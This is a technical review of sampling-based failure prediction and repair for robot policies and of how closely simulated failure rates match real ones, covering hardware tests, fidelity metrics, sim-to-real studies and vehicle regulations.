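The bound Õ(d²·ln(1/ε)) omits this factor. Ma and colleagues state that their bound is polynomial in d only if LR² grows no faster than the logarithm of d. Even if LR² equals ln d, the factor is d⁴⁰, or 10⁸⁰ for a hundred parameters. *Sharp convergence rates for Langevin dynamics in the nonconvex setting* (2018) proves a bound for a related sampler and includes the exponential factor in the main result. Ma and colleagues' L also covers the whole log-density, including the prior, so it can be larger than the L Dawson and Fan use, which covers only the cost.

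In the smaller robot search task, the prior allows 50 points on the hiding robots' paths to lie anywhere in a 3.2 m by 2 m arena. A ball containing all these possibilities has R² of at least 178. Even with L = 0.01, the factor is about 10³¹. Doubling the number of hiders doubles R² and squares the factor, so the bound grows exponentially with the dimension.

A bell-curve prior has the same curvature everywhere, so R can be zero and the exponential factor disappears. But if the prior also curves more strongly than the cost, the combined distribution has only one peak. The theorem then guarantees fast sampling, but there is only one kind of failure for the chain to find. If the distribution has several separate peaks, R must be positive and the exponential factor returns.

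The theorem gives only an upper limit, so it doesn't show that MALA is slow in practice. It also gives no lower limit for samplers without gradients, so evidence that gradients help has to come from the experiments.

Ma and colleagues prove that sampling can be much faster than searching for the worst case. They construct a function whose lowest point lies in one of exponentially many small pockets, so any optimiser needs exponentially many steps to find it. A sampler needs far fewer steps because its problem is easier. It can represent the distribution well without visiting a pocket that holds almost no probability. In failure prediction, sampling therefore represents the common failures well but may miss a very rare one, however severe.

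Dawson and colleagues also derive a formula for the policies that the loop produces in the long run, and conclude that the loop favours policies that avoid failure. The derivation does not hold in general, because it treats both sampling steps as sampling from one joint distribution of policies and environment parameters. The repair step makes pairs in which the policy survives more likely, while the failure step makes pairs in which it fails more likely, and no joint distribution can do both unless the cost is the sum of one part that depends only on θ and another that depends only on φ. The loop may still favour safe policies, as it appears to in the experiments, but this formula isn't evidence that it does.

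### Results in simulation

The two papers cover nine kinds of problem:

| Problem | What varies | Entries in φ | Entries in θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots searching for hidden robots | hiders' paths | 100 or 200 | 60 or 120 |
| Drone formation | wind | 1,280 | 30 or 100 |
| Power grid | state of each line | 20 or 80 | 32 or 98 |
| Fighter jet avoiding the ground | start of the flight | 5 | 1,800 |
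| Arm pushing an object | object, measurement noise | 7 | 1,200 |
| Car overtaking on a highway, camera | other cars' actions | 20 | 64,000 |
| Car at an intersection, camera | other cars' actions | 30 | 64,000 |
| Drone among obstacles, camera | wind, obstacle positions | 12 | 84,000 |
| Arm grasping an object, camera | object positions | 4 | 266,000 |

In 2023, Dawson and Fan compared their method with domain randomisation and adversarial gradient descent, a form of adversarial training that follows the slope of the cost. They then tested each final design on 100,000 random draws from the prior to see whether the predicted failures covered the worst that could happen.

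On the drone formation and the power grid, both baselines wrongly indicated that an unsafe design had survived every predicted failure. The random draws showed a long tail of failures that neither baseline had predicted. Fan reports in *Efficiently predicting and repairing failure modes via sampling* that 17% of failures on the grid were worse than the worst case the adversarial baseline predicted.

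Randomisation fails here because it rarely samples a particular pair of line outages. At the prior's 5% per power line, a given pair is out together in 0.25% of draws, so the ten random cases used for the grid have only about a 2.5% chance of including it. The adversarial baseline gets stuck at a nearby peak of the cost, so once the design handles that peak, the predicted failures look harmless.

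The sampling method predicted the worst cases in these tests, with and without gradients. On the robot search task, adversarial gradient descent also found useful failures. Randomisation sometimes gave a lower average cost. The sampling method's grid designs cost more in good conditions because they kept more in reserve. Dawson and Fan suggest mixing predicted failures with ordinary random cases during repair, but did not test this.

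For RADIUM, Dawson and colleagues added a baseline called Learning to Collide, which uses reinforcement learning to search for failures. They measured failure rates on 1,000 random draws and repeated each experiment with four random seeds. On the problems without a camera, methods that use gradients beat methods that don't, and RADIUM did best in both groups.

Gradients helped less for camera-based policies. Adversarial gradient descent did no better than Learning to Collide, possibly because objects hiding one another made the gradients erratic. RADIUM still reached low failure rates with or without gradients, and the gradient version did better on some tasks. Its developers credit MALA's acceptance rule, which can reject a large step caused by a bad gradient. If they are right, a team with an ordinary simulator loses fairly little by using the gradient-free version for these policies.

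In the highway task, the car had to overtake two other vehicles. The repaired car avoided the risky overtaking manoeuvre, which is safer, but the reported measures, failure rate and cost, do not show how often it still overtook anyone. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from no longer trying to overtake.

### The test on a real car

The main hardware test used a one-tenth-scale race car with a depth camera. The car's policy combined a controller that followed a planned path, a rule that braked for cars ahead, and a neural network that used the camera image to steer and accelerate.

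RADIUM predicted failures for this policy in simulation, and the worst of them caused a real crash when the researchers recreated it. They then repaired the policy using only simulated failures. The repaired car avoided a crash in the new worst case that RADIUM predicted for it. For a less selective comparison, both policies drove under conditions drawn from the prior:

| Policy | Failures in 1,000 simulated runs | Failures in 20 real runs | 95% interval for the real rate |
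|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.4% | 25% | 9% to 49% |
| Repaired | 0.6% | 5% | 0.1% to 25% |

The simulated improvement is far too large to be due to chance. On the real car, the original policy failed in 5 of 20 runs and the repaired policy in 1 of 20, so the paper's claim of a fivefold improvement is based on only six failures. If the two policies were equally good, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be 0.18 by Fisher's exact test, well above the usual limit of 0.05. If both policies drove under the same 20 conditions, a test that pairs the runs gives 0.125 at best. The repair probably did help, since failures fell both in simulation and on the real car, but showing this with real runs alone would take at least 50 per policy if the true failure rates are 25% and 5%.

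The same small sample is much stronger evidence that the simulator was wrong about the original policy. If the real failure rate were the simulated 4.4%, the chance of five or more failures in 20 runs would be about one in 700. The simulated rate is also uncertain, but even at 5.9%, near the top of its range, the chance is only about one in 190. The real car crashed more often than the simulator predicted, probably at least twice as often.

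The repaired policy shows no such conflict. A true failure rate of 0.6% would produce at least one failure in 20 runs about 11% of the time. But 20 runs are too few to confirm a rate that low, and the large error in the 4.4% figure is a reason to be cautious about relying on the 0.6%.

The other hardware tests were demonstrations without failure rates. In an arena with three searching and five hiding robots, the hiders easily escaped the original search pattern but not the optimised one. Planning took 41 seconds. Dawson and Fan also had a robot arm push a bottle aside. The original policy knocked the bottle over, and the repaired one did not.

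The pushing simulator was deliberately crude, treating the bottle as a cylinder on a flat table. Dawson and Fan point out that it would miss a bottle tipping because its edge caught on a bump. It could also predict a fall that wouldn't happen, because friction drops once an object starts to slide, which can keep a real bottle upright. In MIT News, Dawson said the real system fails and succeeds when predicted. That fairly described the demonstration, but the later results with the car show how much predicted and real failure rates can differ.

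### Limits and later work

Dawson and colleagues name the simulator as the method's main limitation. It has to be accurate enough to produce the failures of interest, and RADIUM can't predict failures caused by anything the simulator leaves out, such as a loose cable or a lost data packet. The gradient version also needs a differentiable simulator, which is harder to find. CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, isn't differentiable, so it couldn't be used in the comparison.

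The researchers also suggest, without testing the idea separately, that sampling noise helps avoid failures that exist only because of quirks in the simulator. This is plausible for a quirk that affects a very narrow range of conditions, because the noise would soon move the chain out of that range. The noise would not help if the simulator's tyre grip were wrong everywhere.

Both papers consider only continuous parameters, so the state of a power line in their grid varies smoothly between on and off. Dawson and Fan say that a gradient-free sampler could handle discrete parameters alongside MALA, but leave this for future work.

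Later work by the same researchers relies more on data from real systems. Dawson's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Breaking things so you don't have to*, adds a way to infer the causes of past failures and applies it to scheduling failures in a national air transport network. *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations* (Parashar, Garg and colleagues, 2025) addresses the case in which engineers know the system only partly and simulation alone is unreliable.

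Other groups have worked on the same problems. *Fail2Progress* (2025) generates simulated training data around a real robot's failures. It uses Stein variational inference, which moves a whole set of samples together. RADIUM could use this method in place of MALA. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) looks for changes in lighting, distracting objects and object positions that make a camera-based policy fail, and predicts how much its performance will drop.

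## What it means for a simulator to be faithful enough

Whether a simulator is faithful enough depends on what it is used for. RADIUM's simulator greatly underestimated how often the original race car would fail, so an engineer could not have relied on it for the failure rate. But the repair developed in it probably made the real car safer, so an engineer who only wanted a better policy could have used it.

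*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the reality gap from the performance gap. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and the real environment, both in how the world responds to actions and in what the sensors return. The performance gap is the absolute difference between a single policy's average score in simulation and its average score in reality. A policy that tolerates the differences between the environments can have a small performance gap even in a fairly crude simulator. A small performance gap also doesn't prove that the simulator is accurate, because its errors may cancel.

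### Three questions and what they demand

Comparing two policies usually requires the least fidelity from a simulator, because an error that affects both in the same way does not change their order. Finding the conditions that cause failure requires more, since at least some of the simulated failures must also happen in reality. Estimating the failure rate is usually hardest, because the rate depends on the whole boundary of the failure set and on the prior. When failures are rare, a small shift in the boundary can change the rate by a large factor.

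This order is only a rule of thumb. A simulator can give the right failure rate and still be wrong about which cases fail, if the real failures it misses are exactly as probable as its false alarms.

Suppose the braking car's brakes take 0.4 s to engage, but the simulator uses 0.3 s and is otherwise perfect. At 15 m/s, the real car travels 1.5 m further than the simulated one before it starts to slow down. The table shows how this error affects the original policy, the repaired policy and a new policy that drives at 10 m/s and brakes 12.3 m before the obstacle.

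| Policy | Simulated failure rate | Real failure rate | Real rate ÷ simulated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 15 m/s, brakes at 25 m | 0.0025 | 0.027 | 11 |
| Repaired: 15 m/s, brakes at 30 m | 3 in 10 million | 4 in a million | 16 |
| Slow: 10 m/s, brakes at 12.3 m | 0.0012 | 0.043 | 36 |

The simulator correctly ranks the repaired policy above the original, even though it predicts far too few crashes for both. But it wrongly ranks the slow policy above the original, which crashes about twice as often as the slow policy in simulation. In reality, the slow policy crashes about 1.6 times as often as the original. The longer delay affects the slow policy more because it uses up 1 m of the 9.3 m that the slow car had left for braking, or 11%, compared with 7% for the original.

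### Measuring whether the ranking is right

The usual measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation r between the real success rates R₁, …, R_N of N policies and their simulated success rates S₁, …, S_N:

r = Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √(Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² · Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)²)

R̄ and S̄ are the average real and simulated success rates. An r of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, which can be far from the line where real and simulated rates are equal. If every simulated success rate were half the real one, r would still be 1.

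Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, point out two other drawbacks. Correlation penalises a simulator that ranks every policy correctly but whose results follow a curve instead of a line. And when all the policies are about equally good, the noise in a few real trials can change r drastically. Their own simulated environments aim only to preserve the relative performance of policies, so they propose a measure for that purpose, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV):

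MMRV = (1/N) · Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · 1{(Sᵢ < Sⱼ) ≠ (Rᵢ < Rⱼ)}

The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) is based on pairs of policies that the simulator ranks in the wrong order. For each policy, it takes the largest difference in real success rate between that policy and any policy it is misranked against, then averages these differences over all policies. The best value is zero, and misranking two policies that perform almost equally well raises MMRV very little.

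For the three braking policies, the correlation is about 0.61. The simulator ranks the original and slow policies, whose real rates differ by 0.016, in the wrong order, and ranks the repaired one correctly. The MMRV is therefore (0.016 + 0.016 + 0)/3, or about 0.011. Any simulator would score well here, however badly it ranked the policies, because all three succeed more than 95% of the time. So MMRV is of little use for judging rare failures unless it is compared with the spread of the real failure rates.

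Policies that fail often give both measures more to work with. Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *SimFoundry*, present a system that builds a simulated scene from a single video of the real one. They ran up to five robot policies on seven tasks, in reality and in simulation, and report an average correlation of 0.911 and an average MMRV of 0.018. Three of the tasks show how much these averages can hide:

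| Task | Real success (%) | Simulated success (%) | r | MMRV | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack dishware | 100, 100, 40 | 34, 64, 0 | 0.883 | 0.000 | 47 |
| Throw away trash | 20, 48, 0 | 0, 4, 0 | 0.910 | 0.067 | 21 |
| Put marker in cup | 40, 92, 28, 88, 88 | 40, 88, 28, 88, 80 | 0.995 | 0.008 | 2 |

In the dishware task, a robot arm has to put a bowl on a plate and a cup in the bowl. Two policies never failed in reality, but in simulation one failed two times out of three and the other about one time in three. The MMRV is still a perfect zero, because the two policies are tied in reality and the formula weights a ranking error by the real difference. The correlation of 0.88 comes from three points, which would produce a correlation that high about 16% of the time even if the real and simulated results were unrelated (and normally distributed).

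The correlation for the trash task rests on even less. Ranawaka and colleagues describe 25 runs per task, so 4% is a single simulated success. Without it, every simulated rate would be zero and the correlation would be undefined. (The 34% for dishware is not a possible share of 25 runs, so that figure must have a different basis or contain a slip.)

With the marker, by contrast, the simulated success rates were off by two points on average, so an engineer could use them directly. Across the three tasks, the correlations range only from 0.88 to 0.995, while the average errors range from 2 to 47 points. The average error is therefore a better guide than the correlation to how accurately a simulator predicts the failure rate.

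Ranawaka and colleagues got a better match on the dishware task by starting the simulated runs with part of the work already done. Simulated success rose to 64%, 80% and 24%, and the correlation rose to 0.96. This helps locate where the simulated policies go wrong, but it doesn't show that the simulator predicts success rates any better, because the real robots still had to do the whole task.

### Missed failures, false alarms and errors in the rate

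To find out whether a simulator fails under the right conditions, an engineer has to run the same policy under the same φ in both worlds and compare the outcomes. Two shares summarise the errors:

missed share = P(safe in simulation | failure in reality)

false-alarm share = P(safe in reality | failure in simulation)

With the wrong delay, the simulated original car crashes at frictions below 0.56 and the real one below 0.60. Every simulated crash would also happen in reality, so the false-alarm share is zero. But the simulator misses every crash between 0.56 and 0.60, where most real crashes happen, so the missed share is 91%. If the real delay were 0.2 s instead, the simulator would miss no crashes, but 93% of the crashes it predicted would be false alarms.

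The simulator that misses failures works well for falsification, because every counterexample it produces is genuine. Repair requires a more accurate simulator. In simulation, braking at 27.5 m fixed the counterexample at a friction of 0.50, but that is too late for the real car, which needs 28.9 m to stop. Braking at 30 m works both in simulation and on the real car, because its margin happens to be larger than the simulator's error.

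False alarms waste engineers' time and can make a repaired policy more cautious than necessary. Missed failures are worse because the simulator's output gives no sign of them. *ManiGuard*, a benchmark for household robots by Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), contains a clear case in a task where a robot arm has to retrieve an object from crowded tableware without dropping or toppling anything. The researchers ran three policies 30 times each on a simulated version with changed conditions, such as moved objects, and did the same on a real arm in a roughly matching scene.

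| Policy | Simulated success | Real success | Simulated safety violations | Real safety violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ | 60% | 90% | 0% | 57% |
| π₀ | 50% | 60% | 0% | 67% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 27% | 13% | 0% | 53% |

Success here means reaching the goal, even if something fell over on the way. The simulator ranks the policies correctly by success, but its runs show none of the safety violations that occurred in more than half of the real runs. The simulated and real scenes matched only approximately, so part of this difference may come from the set-up. Still, a developer who validated this simulator on success rates would have had no reason to suspect a safety problem.

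The natural measure of error in the failure rate is |P_sim − P_real|, the absolute difference between the simulated and real rates. For the original braking car, it is 0.024. For the repaired car, the simulated rate is 16 times too low, yet the absolute error is only about 4 in a million, which seems negligible. When failures are rare, engineers should also report the ratio of the two rates.

*Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Yang, Eppner et al., 2025) also lists measures beyond success rates. One is the divergence between simulated and real trajectories. It can help locate an error, but it is an unreliable guide to whether outcomes match, because two very different paths can both end safely and a difference of a centimetre can decide whether a glass falls. Another is the probability that the real success rate exceeds a chosen threshold, given the simulated rate. This is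 close to what someone deciding on a release needs, but calculating it requires data on how simulated and real rates relate, and the paper leaves this to future experiments.

### How small errors add up over a run

Engineers may hope to avoid comparing whole runs by showing that the simulator is accurate at every single step. There is a simple bound for this. Suppose that, after the same history, the simulated and the real probability distributions of the next step differ by at most ε in total variation. This means that no event has a probability in one distribution more than ε higher or lower than in the other. The argument compares two imaginary runs of the same policy:

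1. Start one run in simulation and one in reality from the same state.
2. Draw the next step of both runs together. Because the distributions differ by at most ε, there is a way of drawing the pair that follows both distributions and makes the two steps identical with a probability of at least 1 − ε.
3. As long as the steps have been identical, the two runs share the same history, so the same argument applies to the next step. The runs are identical for all T steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^T.
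4. Identical runs have the same outcome. Only runs that separate somewhere can end in a failure in one world and not in the other.

This gives

|P_sim − P_real| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^T ≤ Tε

The bound is useful for frequent failures. With ε = 0.001 and runs of 50 steps, each simulated failure rate is within 5 percentage points of the real one. If one policy fails in 10% of simulated runs and another in 30%, the second must also fail more often in reality.

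This error bound is useless for rare failures. With ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, a simulated rate of one in a million is compatible with any real rate from zero to about 9.5%. Even for a single step, the permitted error of 0.001 is a thousand times the simulated rate. To guarantee that the real rate is at most two in a million over 100 steps, ε would have to be 10⁻⁸ or less. Measurement could not confirm that in a reasonable time. By the 3/N rule, ruling out one event that the simulator omits, with a probability of 10⁻⁸ per step, takes 300 million real steps in which the event never occurs. At ten steps a second, that is almost a year of continuous operation.

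The worst case can occur, so a cleverer proof would not improve the guarantee. If a fatal disturbance occurs with probability 0.001 per step in reality but is missing from the simulator, a policy that never fails in simulation will fail in 9.5% of real 100-step runs. A better guarantee requires knowing where the simulator's errors are and whether they affect safety.

The bound can also be far too pessimistic. In the braking example, the simulated brakes always take hold after exactly 0.3 s, which never happens with the real ones, so ε is 1 and the bound allows any failure rate. The actual rate rose from 0.0025 to 0.027.

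Aljalbout and colleagues define the reality gap as an average over real situations instead of a worst case. The bound still holds if ε is the average total variation over all steps of the policy's own real runs. An average of 0.001 may mean that the simulator is slightly wrong at every step, or that it is completely wrong at one step in a thousand. A low average can therefore hide a large error just before a collision.

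### Physics, sensors, timing and behaviour

An engineer also can't tell from a single fidelity score what to fix. A 0.1 s error in the braking delay has exactly the same effect on the original car as a sensor that overestimates the distance to the obstacle by 1.5 m, or a pedestrian who steps out 1.5 m closer than in the simulation. An average friction of 0.656 instead of 0.70 would also produce the same failure rate. These are errors of timing, sensing, behaviour and physics, and each needs a different measurement.

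Physical fidelity concerns forces and materials. Simulators usually treat robots and objects as perfectly rigid and reduce contact to a few points with simplified friction, as Aljalbout and colleagues explain. They also rarely model the battery. Motors produce less torque when the battery voltage drops, and that voltage depends on the load and the battery's temperature and age. A policy that relies on quick, powerful movements can therefore pass every simulated test but fail on a real robot when its battery is half empty.

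Sensor fidelity concerns what the policy perceives. In *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2*, Chua, Scicluna and Paul (2026) had Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, search a university floor for objects such as a fridge. Its depth camera did not detect glass walls, and in two runs an operator had to stop the robot as it tried to walk through one. The camera's usable range was 3 m, against 5 m in simulation, and motion blur hid objects as large as wheelie bins.

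A real Spot robot found its target in 30 of 66 runs (45.5%), while the same method had reached 53.9% in an earlier simulation study. This 8.4-point gap is a poor measure of the simulator's fidelity because the simulated tests took place in different buildings with fewer kinds of object, and Chua and colleagues removed one stage of the image processing and lowered the detection thresholds for the real robot. With only 66 runs, the gap could also be due to chance.

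Timing fidelity concerns delays and the order of events. Chua and colleagues' robot sent camera images over Wi-Fi to a separate computer, which sent steering commands back. A simulator that pauses the world while the policy computes cannot show what happens when a command arrives late. The length of the simulator's time step also matters, because small numerical integration errors can accumulate over a long run.

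Behavioural fidelity is how closely simulated people and other agents behave like real ones. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, simulated people usually have predefined movements and basic reactions, and a policy can learn to exploit them. If a simulated driver always brakes for a car that cuts in, for example, cutting in looks safe. The ACAS X tests also made an assumption about human behaviour by giving simulated pilots a five-second reaction time.

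How much of each kind of fidelity a simulator needs depends on the question it is used to answer. For a robot that packs boxes in an empty cell, contact fidelity matters and behavioural fidelity hardly does. The reverse is true for a car that merges into traffic on a dry motorway. Engineers can use a sensitivity analysis to decide which assumptions to measure most carefully. They change one assumption at a time within its plausible range, repeat the simulated test, and focus on the assumptions that change the answer most.

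### Why less detail can help training but not testing

Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Sim2Real*, found that robots learned to navigate better in a simulator with less physics. Their policies used a depth camera to steer four-legged robots to a given point in an unfamiliar building. Half of the policies trained with full physics, in which a controller moved the legs 240 times a second and the simulator calculated every contact with the floor. The other half trained in a simulator without movement physics, which once a second placed the robot where its commanded speed would take it.

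The researchers then sent a real Spot through an office lobby, with 15 runs for each type of training:

| Training | Real success |
|---|---|
| Full physics, Habitat simulator | 40% |
| Full physics, iGibson simulator | 67% |
| No physics of movement, Habitat simulator | 100% |

The 15 runs are not fully independent because they covered only five routes, each with three separately trained policies, but the difference between 40% and 100% is too large to dismiss.

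Truong and colleagues give two reasons. First, the simple simulator is much faster. In one comparison, a policy trained in it gathered ten times as much experience in less than half the training time. Second, the policies trained with full physics adapted to quirks of the simulated physics. One of these policies, for a smaller robot, reached its goal in 49.8% of tests in Habitat, where it had trained, but in only 22.3% with full physics in iGibson, although both simulators use the same physics engine.

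A crude simulator can be good enough for training but not for testing. A policy trained in simulation is still tested in reality, which can reveal what it failed to learn. When the simulator itself is the test, no later step catches what it leaves out. In the simple simulator a robot cannot slip or trip, so a search for falls would find none and every policy would look stable.

The simulator's success in training also depended on Spot's own controller, which kept the real robot on its feet. Truong and colleagues name this as a limitation and agree that learning to walk or to handle objects skilfully requires detailed physics. Spot's built-in collision avoidance also stayed on during the real runs, so the researchers counted every approach to within 20 cm of an obstacle as a collision.

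Added detail also has to be correct to improve a prediction. In a simulated copy of the lobby, the iGibson policies succeeded in 20% of runs, compared with 67% in the real lobby. Truong and colleagues improved the simple simulator by measuring 6,000 differences between Spot's commanded and actual speeds and adding similar errors during training. The robot then took more direct paths because the added errors were based on measurements from the real machine.

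Repair combines training and testing, so a policy repaired in a detailed simulator may adapt to that simulator's quirks and then pass all its tests there by relying on them. A sensible precaution is to test the repaired policy in a second simulator with different assumptions before trying it on the real machine.

### What regulators ask for

Carmakers that use simulation as evidence for approving an automated vehicle must show that the simulation is credible. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, permits simulation, especially for scenarios that are difficult to stage on a test track or in real traffic. The manufacturer must demonstrate the tool's scope, its validity for the scenario in question and the correlation of its results with physical tests.

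The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, sets five criteria for assessing a simulation: capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. Manufacturers must document the origin of their data and the expertise of their staff, check the software for errors, analyse which inputs influence the results most, compare simulated with physical tests and characterise the remaining uncertainty. The regulation sets no general numerical limit on how far simulation may differ from reality, so manufacturers must define and justify suitable measures and thresholds. This makes sense if fidelity depends on the question the simulation is meant to answer, but it leaves much to the approval authority's judgement.

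In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft global regulation on automated driving systems and sent it for a vote in June. The draft builds on earlier UN guidelines, whose credibility framework is nearly the same as the EU regulation's. The final wording may change.

Engineers can check a simulator with few physical tests if they compare measurements, such as stopping distance, instead of outcomes, such as collisions. The real braking car with the 0.4 s delay hits the obstacle in about one emergency stop out of 37, so a short series of test stops would probably produce no collisions and miss the simulator's error. But the car's stopping distance is always 1.5 m longer than the simulated one, so a handful of stops would expose the error if the test track's friction is known. Those stops would not establish the failure rate, which also depends on how often real roads are slippery enough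 for a collision.

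## How well simulated results match real ones

Researchers check a simulator by running the same policies in it and on real machines. Most of these studies concern indoor robots and compare success rates. In a smaller group of studies, mainly about driving, researchers test whether individual simulated failures also happen in reality.

### Policies that slid along walls

An early check, *Sim2Real Predictivity* by Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020), tested nine navigation policies in a real laboratory and in a 3D scan of it in the Habitat simulator. With the settings of a 2019 navigation competition, success in simulation barely correlated with success in the real room (r = 0.18).

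The main cause was that the simulator let robots slide along walls instead of stopping when they hit them. The policies had learned to use this to take shortcuts through places that a real robot cannot pass. After the researchers changed the simulator's settings, r rose to 0.844.

The same collision rule would have little effect on the accuracy of predictions about a policy that keeps away from walls. Training had steered these policies towards the simulator's error because exploiting it increased their reward. Repair can also steer a policy towards simulator errors, so a simulator that accurately predicted the original policy's behaviour may be inaccurate for the repaired one.

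SIMPLER, a set of simulated test scenes, avoids this problem by testing policies trained on real data. It places simulated robots and objects in front of an image of the real scene. Li, Hsu and colleagues, who published SIMPLER in 2024 along with the MMRV, reported a strong correlation between the policies' simulated and real performance.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) retested SIMPLER with five newer policies. The average r was only 0.402, ranging from 0.086 when the instructions were reworded to 0.701 when the lighting or image quality changed. This doesn't refute the earlier result, because the policies, tasks and robot were different, but it does show that a simulator's correlation measured in one setting may not hold in another.

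### Reconstructed scenes and generated videos

Many recent studies rebuild a real scene from video or photographs and use a physics engine to simulate movement. Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do this in *PolaRiS*, starting from short video scans, and also add some simulated data to the policies' training. They report that their simulated results correlate much more strongly with real performance than those of older simulated benchmarks.

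*Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (Zhang, Sha and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to soft objects. A robot arm packed a plush toy into a small box, threaded a rope through a clip and pushed a rigid T-shaped block to a target position. Gaussian splatting turns a phone scan into small coloured blobs that a computer can draw from any viewpoint. The simulator models the toy and the rope as masses connected by springs, and the researchers tuned the springs until each simulated object moved like the real one in a video of a person handling it.

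They then removed parts of the simulator to see how the correlation changed:

| Simulator | r, toy | r, rope | r, block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.944 | 0.901 | 0.915 |
| Without colour correction | 0.805 | 0.714 | 0.529 |
| Without fitted physics | 0.694 | 0.832 | 0.905 |
| Nvidia's Isaac Lab | not feasible | 0.237 | 0.649 |

For the block, the colours mattered far more than the friction, because a slight colour shift made the policies push it differently. For the toy, the stiffness of the material mattered most. Testing only the block could have wrongly suggested that modelling the physics carefully wasn't worth the effort.

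*WorldComposer* (Lu, Shen et al., 2026) builds its scenes from a single panoramic image and generates variants with other rooms and objects. It tests four policies at four levels of difficulty, from familiar conditions to an unseen scene with an unseen object.

Other studies use a world model, a neural network trained on recorded data to generate the next camera image from earlier images and the robot's action. The policy responds to each generated image with a new action, which the model uses to generate the next image. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (December 2025), the Gemini Robotics Team built such a model on Google's video generator Veo. The model predicted how eight versions of the team's policies compared with one another in ordinary scenes and in scenes with new objects, backgrounds or distractions.

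Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, point out that systems like the Veo-based one are often closed to outside researchers. Their model runs on one consumer graphics card, and one person recorded the training data for each task in about six hours. On three of the four tasks, policies scored slightly higher in the model than in reality.

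*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) recreated RoboArena, a large real-world comparison of robot policies. Each simulated run started from the first camera images of a real run, and the policy then acted for 30 seconds. The 4,186 runs add up to about 35 hours of robot time and took 100 hours of data-centre graphics processor time. This is cheaper than staffing a robot laboratory, but slow for finding rare failures. At this speed, random sampling would take about 240 processor hours to find a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs.

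*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents HF-WM, a world model with extra training on failures, and evaluates it on 90 RoboArena sessions for each of six policies.

| Study | Policies | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadian and colleagues | 9 | same tests in both worlds | r = 0.18, then 0.844 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 4 types, 12 to 16 saved versions per task | 16 to 27 real runs per version, same starts simulated | r = 0.901 to 0.944 |
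| Gemini Robotics Team | 8 versions | over 1,600 real runs | relative performance predicted |
| Wang and colleagues | 4 types, several saved versions | 20 starts per task in both worlds | strong positive correlation |
| Lu and colleagues | 4 | 20 real and 100 simulated runs per setting | r = 0.91 |
| Jeon and colleagues | 8 | 4,186 simulated runs against the real leaderboard | r = 0.989 |
| Tu and colleagues | 6 | 90 sessions per policy | r = 0.983, average error 2.4 points |

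SimFoundry's average of 0.911 falls in the same range.

### What a correlation near 1 leaves open

Even with only six or eight policies, an r above 0.98 is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The usual 95% confidence interval is 0.94 to 0.998 for eight policies with r = 0.989, and 0.84 to 0.998 for six policies with r = 0.983. These intervals assume that the policies are a random sample and that the success rates are roughly normally distributed. The value of r also depends on which policies the researchers chose, which is a bigger problem than the small number of policies.

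Suppose each simulated success rate equals the real one plus an unrelated error. If the real rates have a standard deviation of σ and the errors have a standard deviation of s, then

r = σ/√(σ² + s²)

When a simulator has errors of 3 percentage points and the policies differ widely, say σ = 20 points, the correlation r is 0.989. With the same simulator, r drops to 0.71 if the policies differ by only σ = 3 points. This week's version of a policy usually differs from last week's by a similarly small amount, so the published correlation is too optimistic for choosing between them.

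Several studies deliberately include a wide range of results. Zhang and colleagues include policy versions saved at different stages of training. Lu and colleagues plot each policy at all four levels of difficulty, so part of their correlation may arise because unfamiliar scenes and objects are harder both in simulation and in the real world. That would produce a positive correlation even if simulated results did not distinguish between the four policies.

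**AI judges can be wrong.** A generated video contains no object positions that a program could check, so Jeon and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to score the runs, and Tu and colleagues used GPT-5. *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a survey by Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), reports that the best of 13 AI judges reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77 on a benchmark of robot manipulation outcomes. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge recognises, so guessing would give 0.5.

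A judge can misclassify many runs and still produce success rates that correlate perfectly with the real ones. For example, if a judge recognises 77% of successes and 77% of failures, policies that really succeed in 20%, 50% and 80% of runs will appear to succeed in about 34%, 50% and 66%. These points lie on a straight line, so r is still 1. But if a policy fails in only 1% of runs, the same judge will report failures in about 24%, and only about one in thirty of those will be real. GPT-5 may well have judged the HF-WM videos more accurately than this, since the average error was only 2.4 points, although errors in opposite directions would also cancel out.

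Checks written as code also have faults. Li, Luo and colleagues cite an analysis in which about a quarter of failed runs had a success condition that was missing from the instruction or contradicted it. Such a run counts as a failure even if the robot did what it was told.

**Partial credit** makes the judge's task different from finding failures. Jeon and colleagues asked the judge to score from 0 to 5 and give credit for progress made before the video went wrong, for instance before an object vanished. This is fairer to the policies and probably improves the ranking. But a run that breaks off halfway doesn't show whether the robot would have dropped the object a few seconds later.

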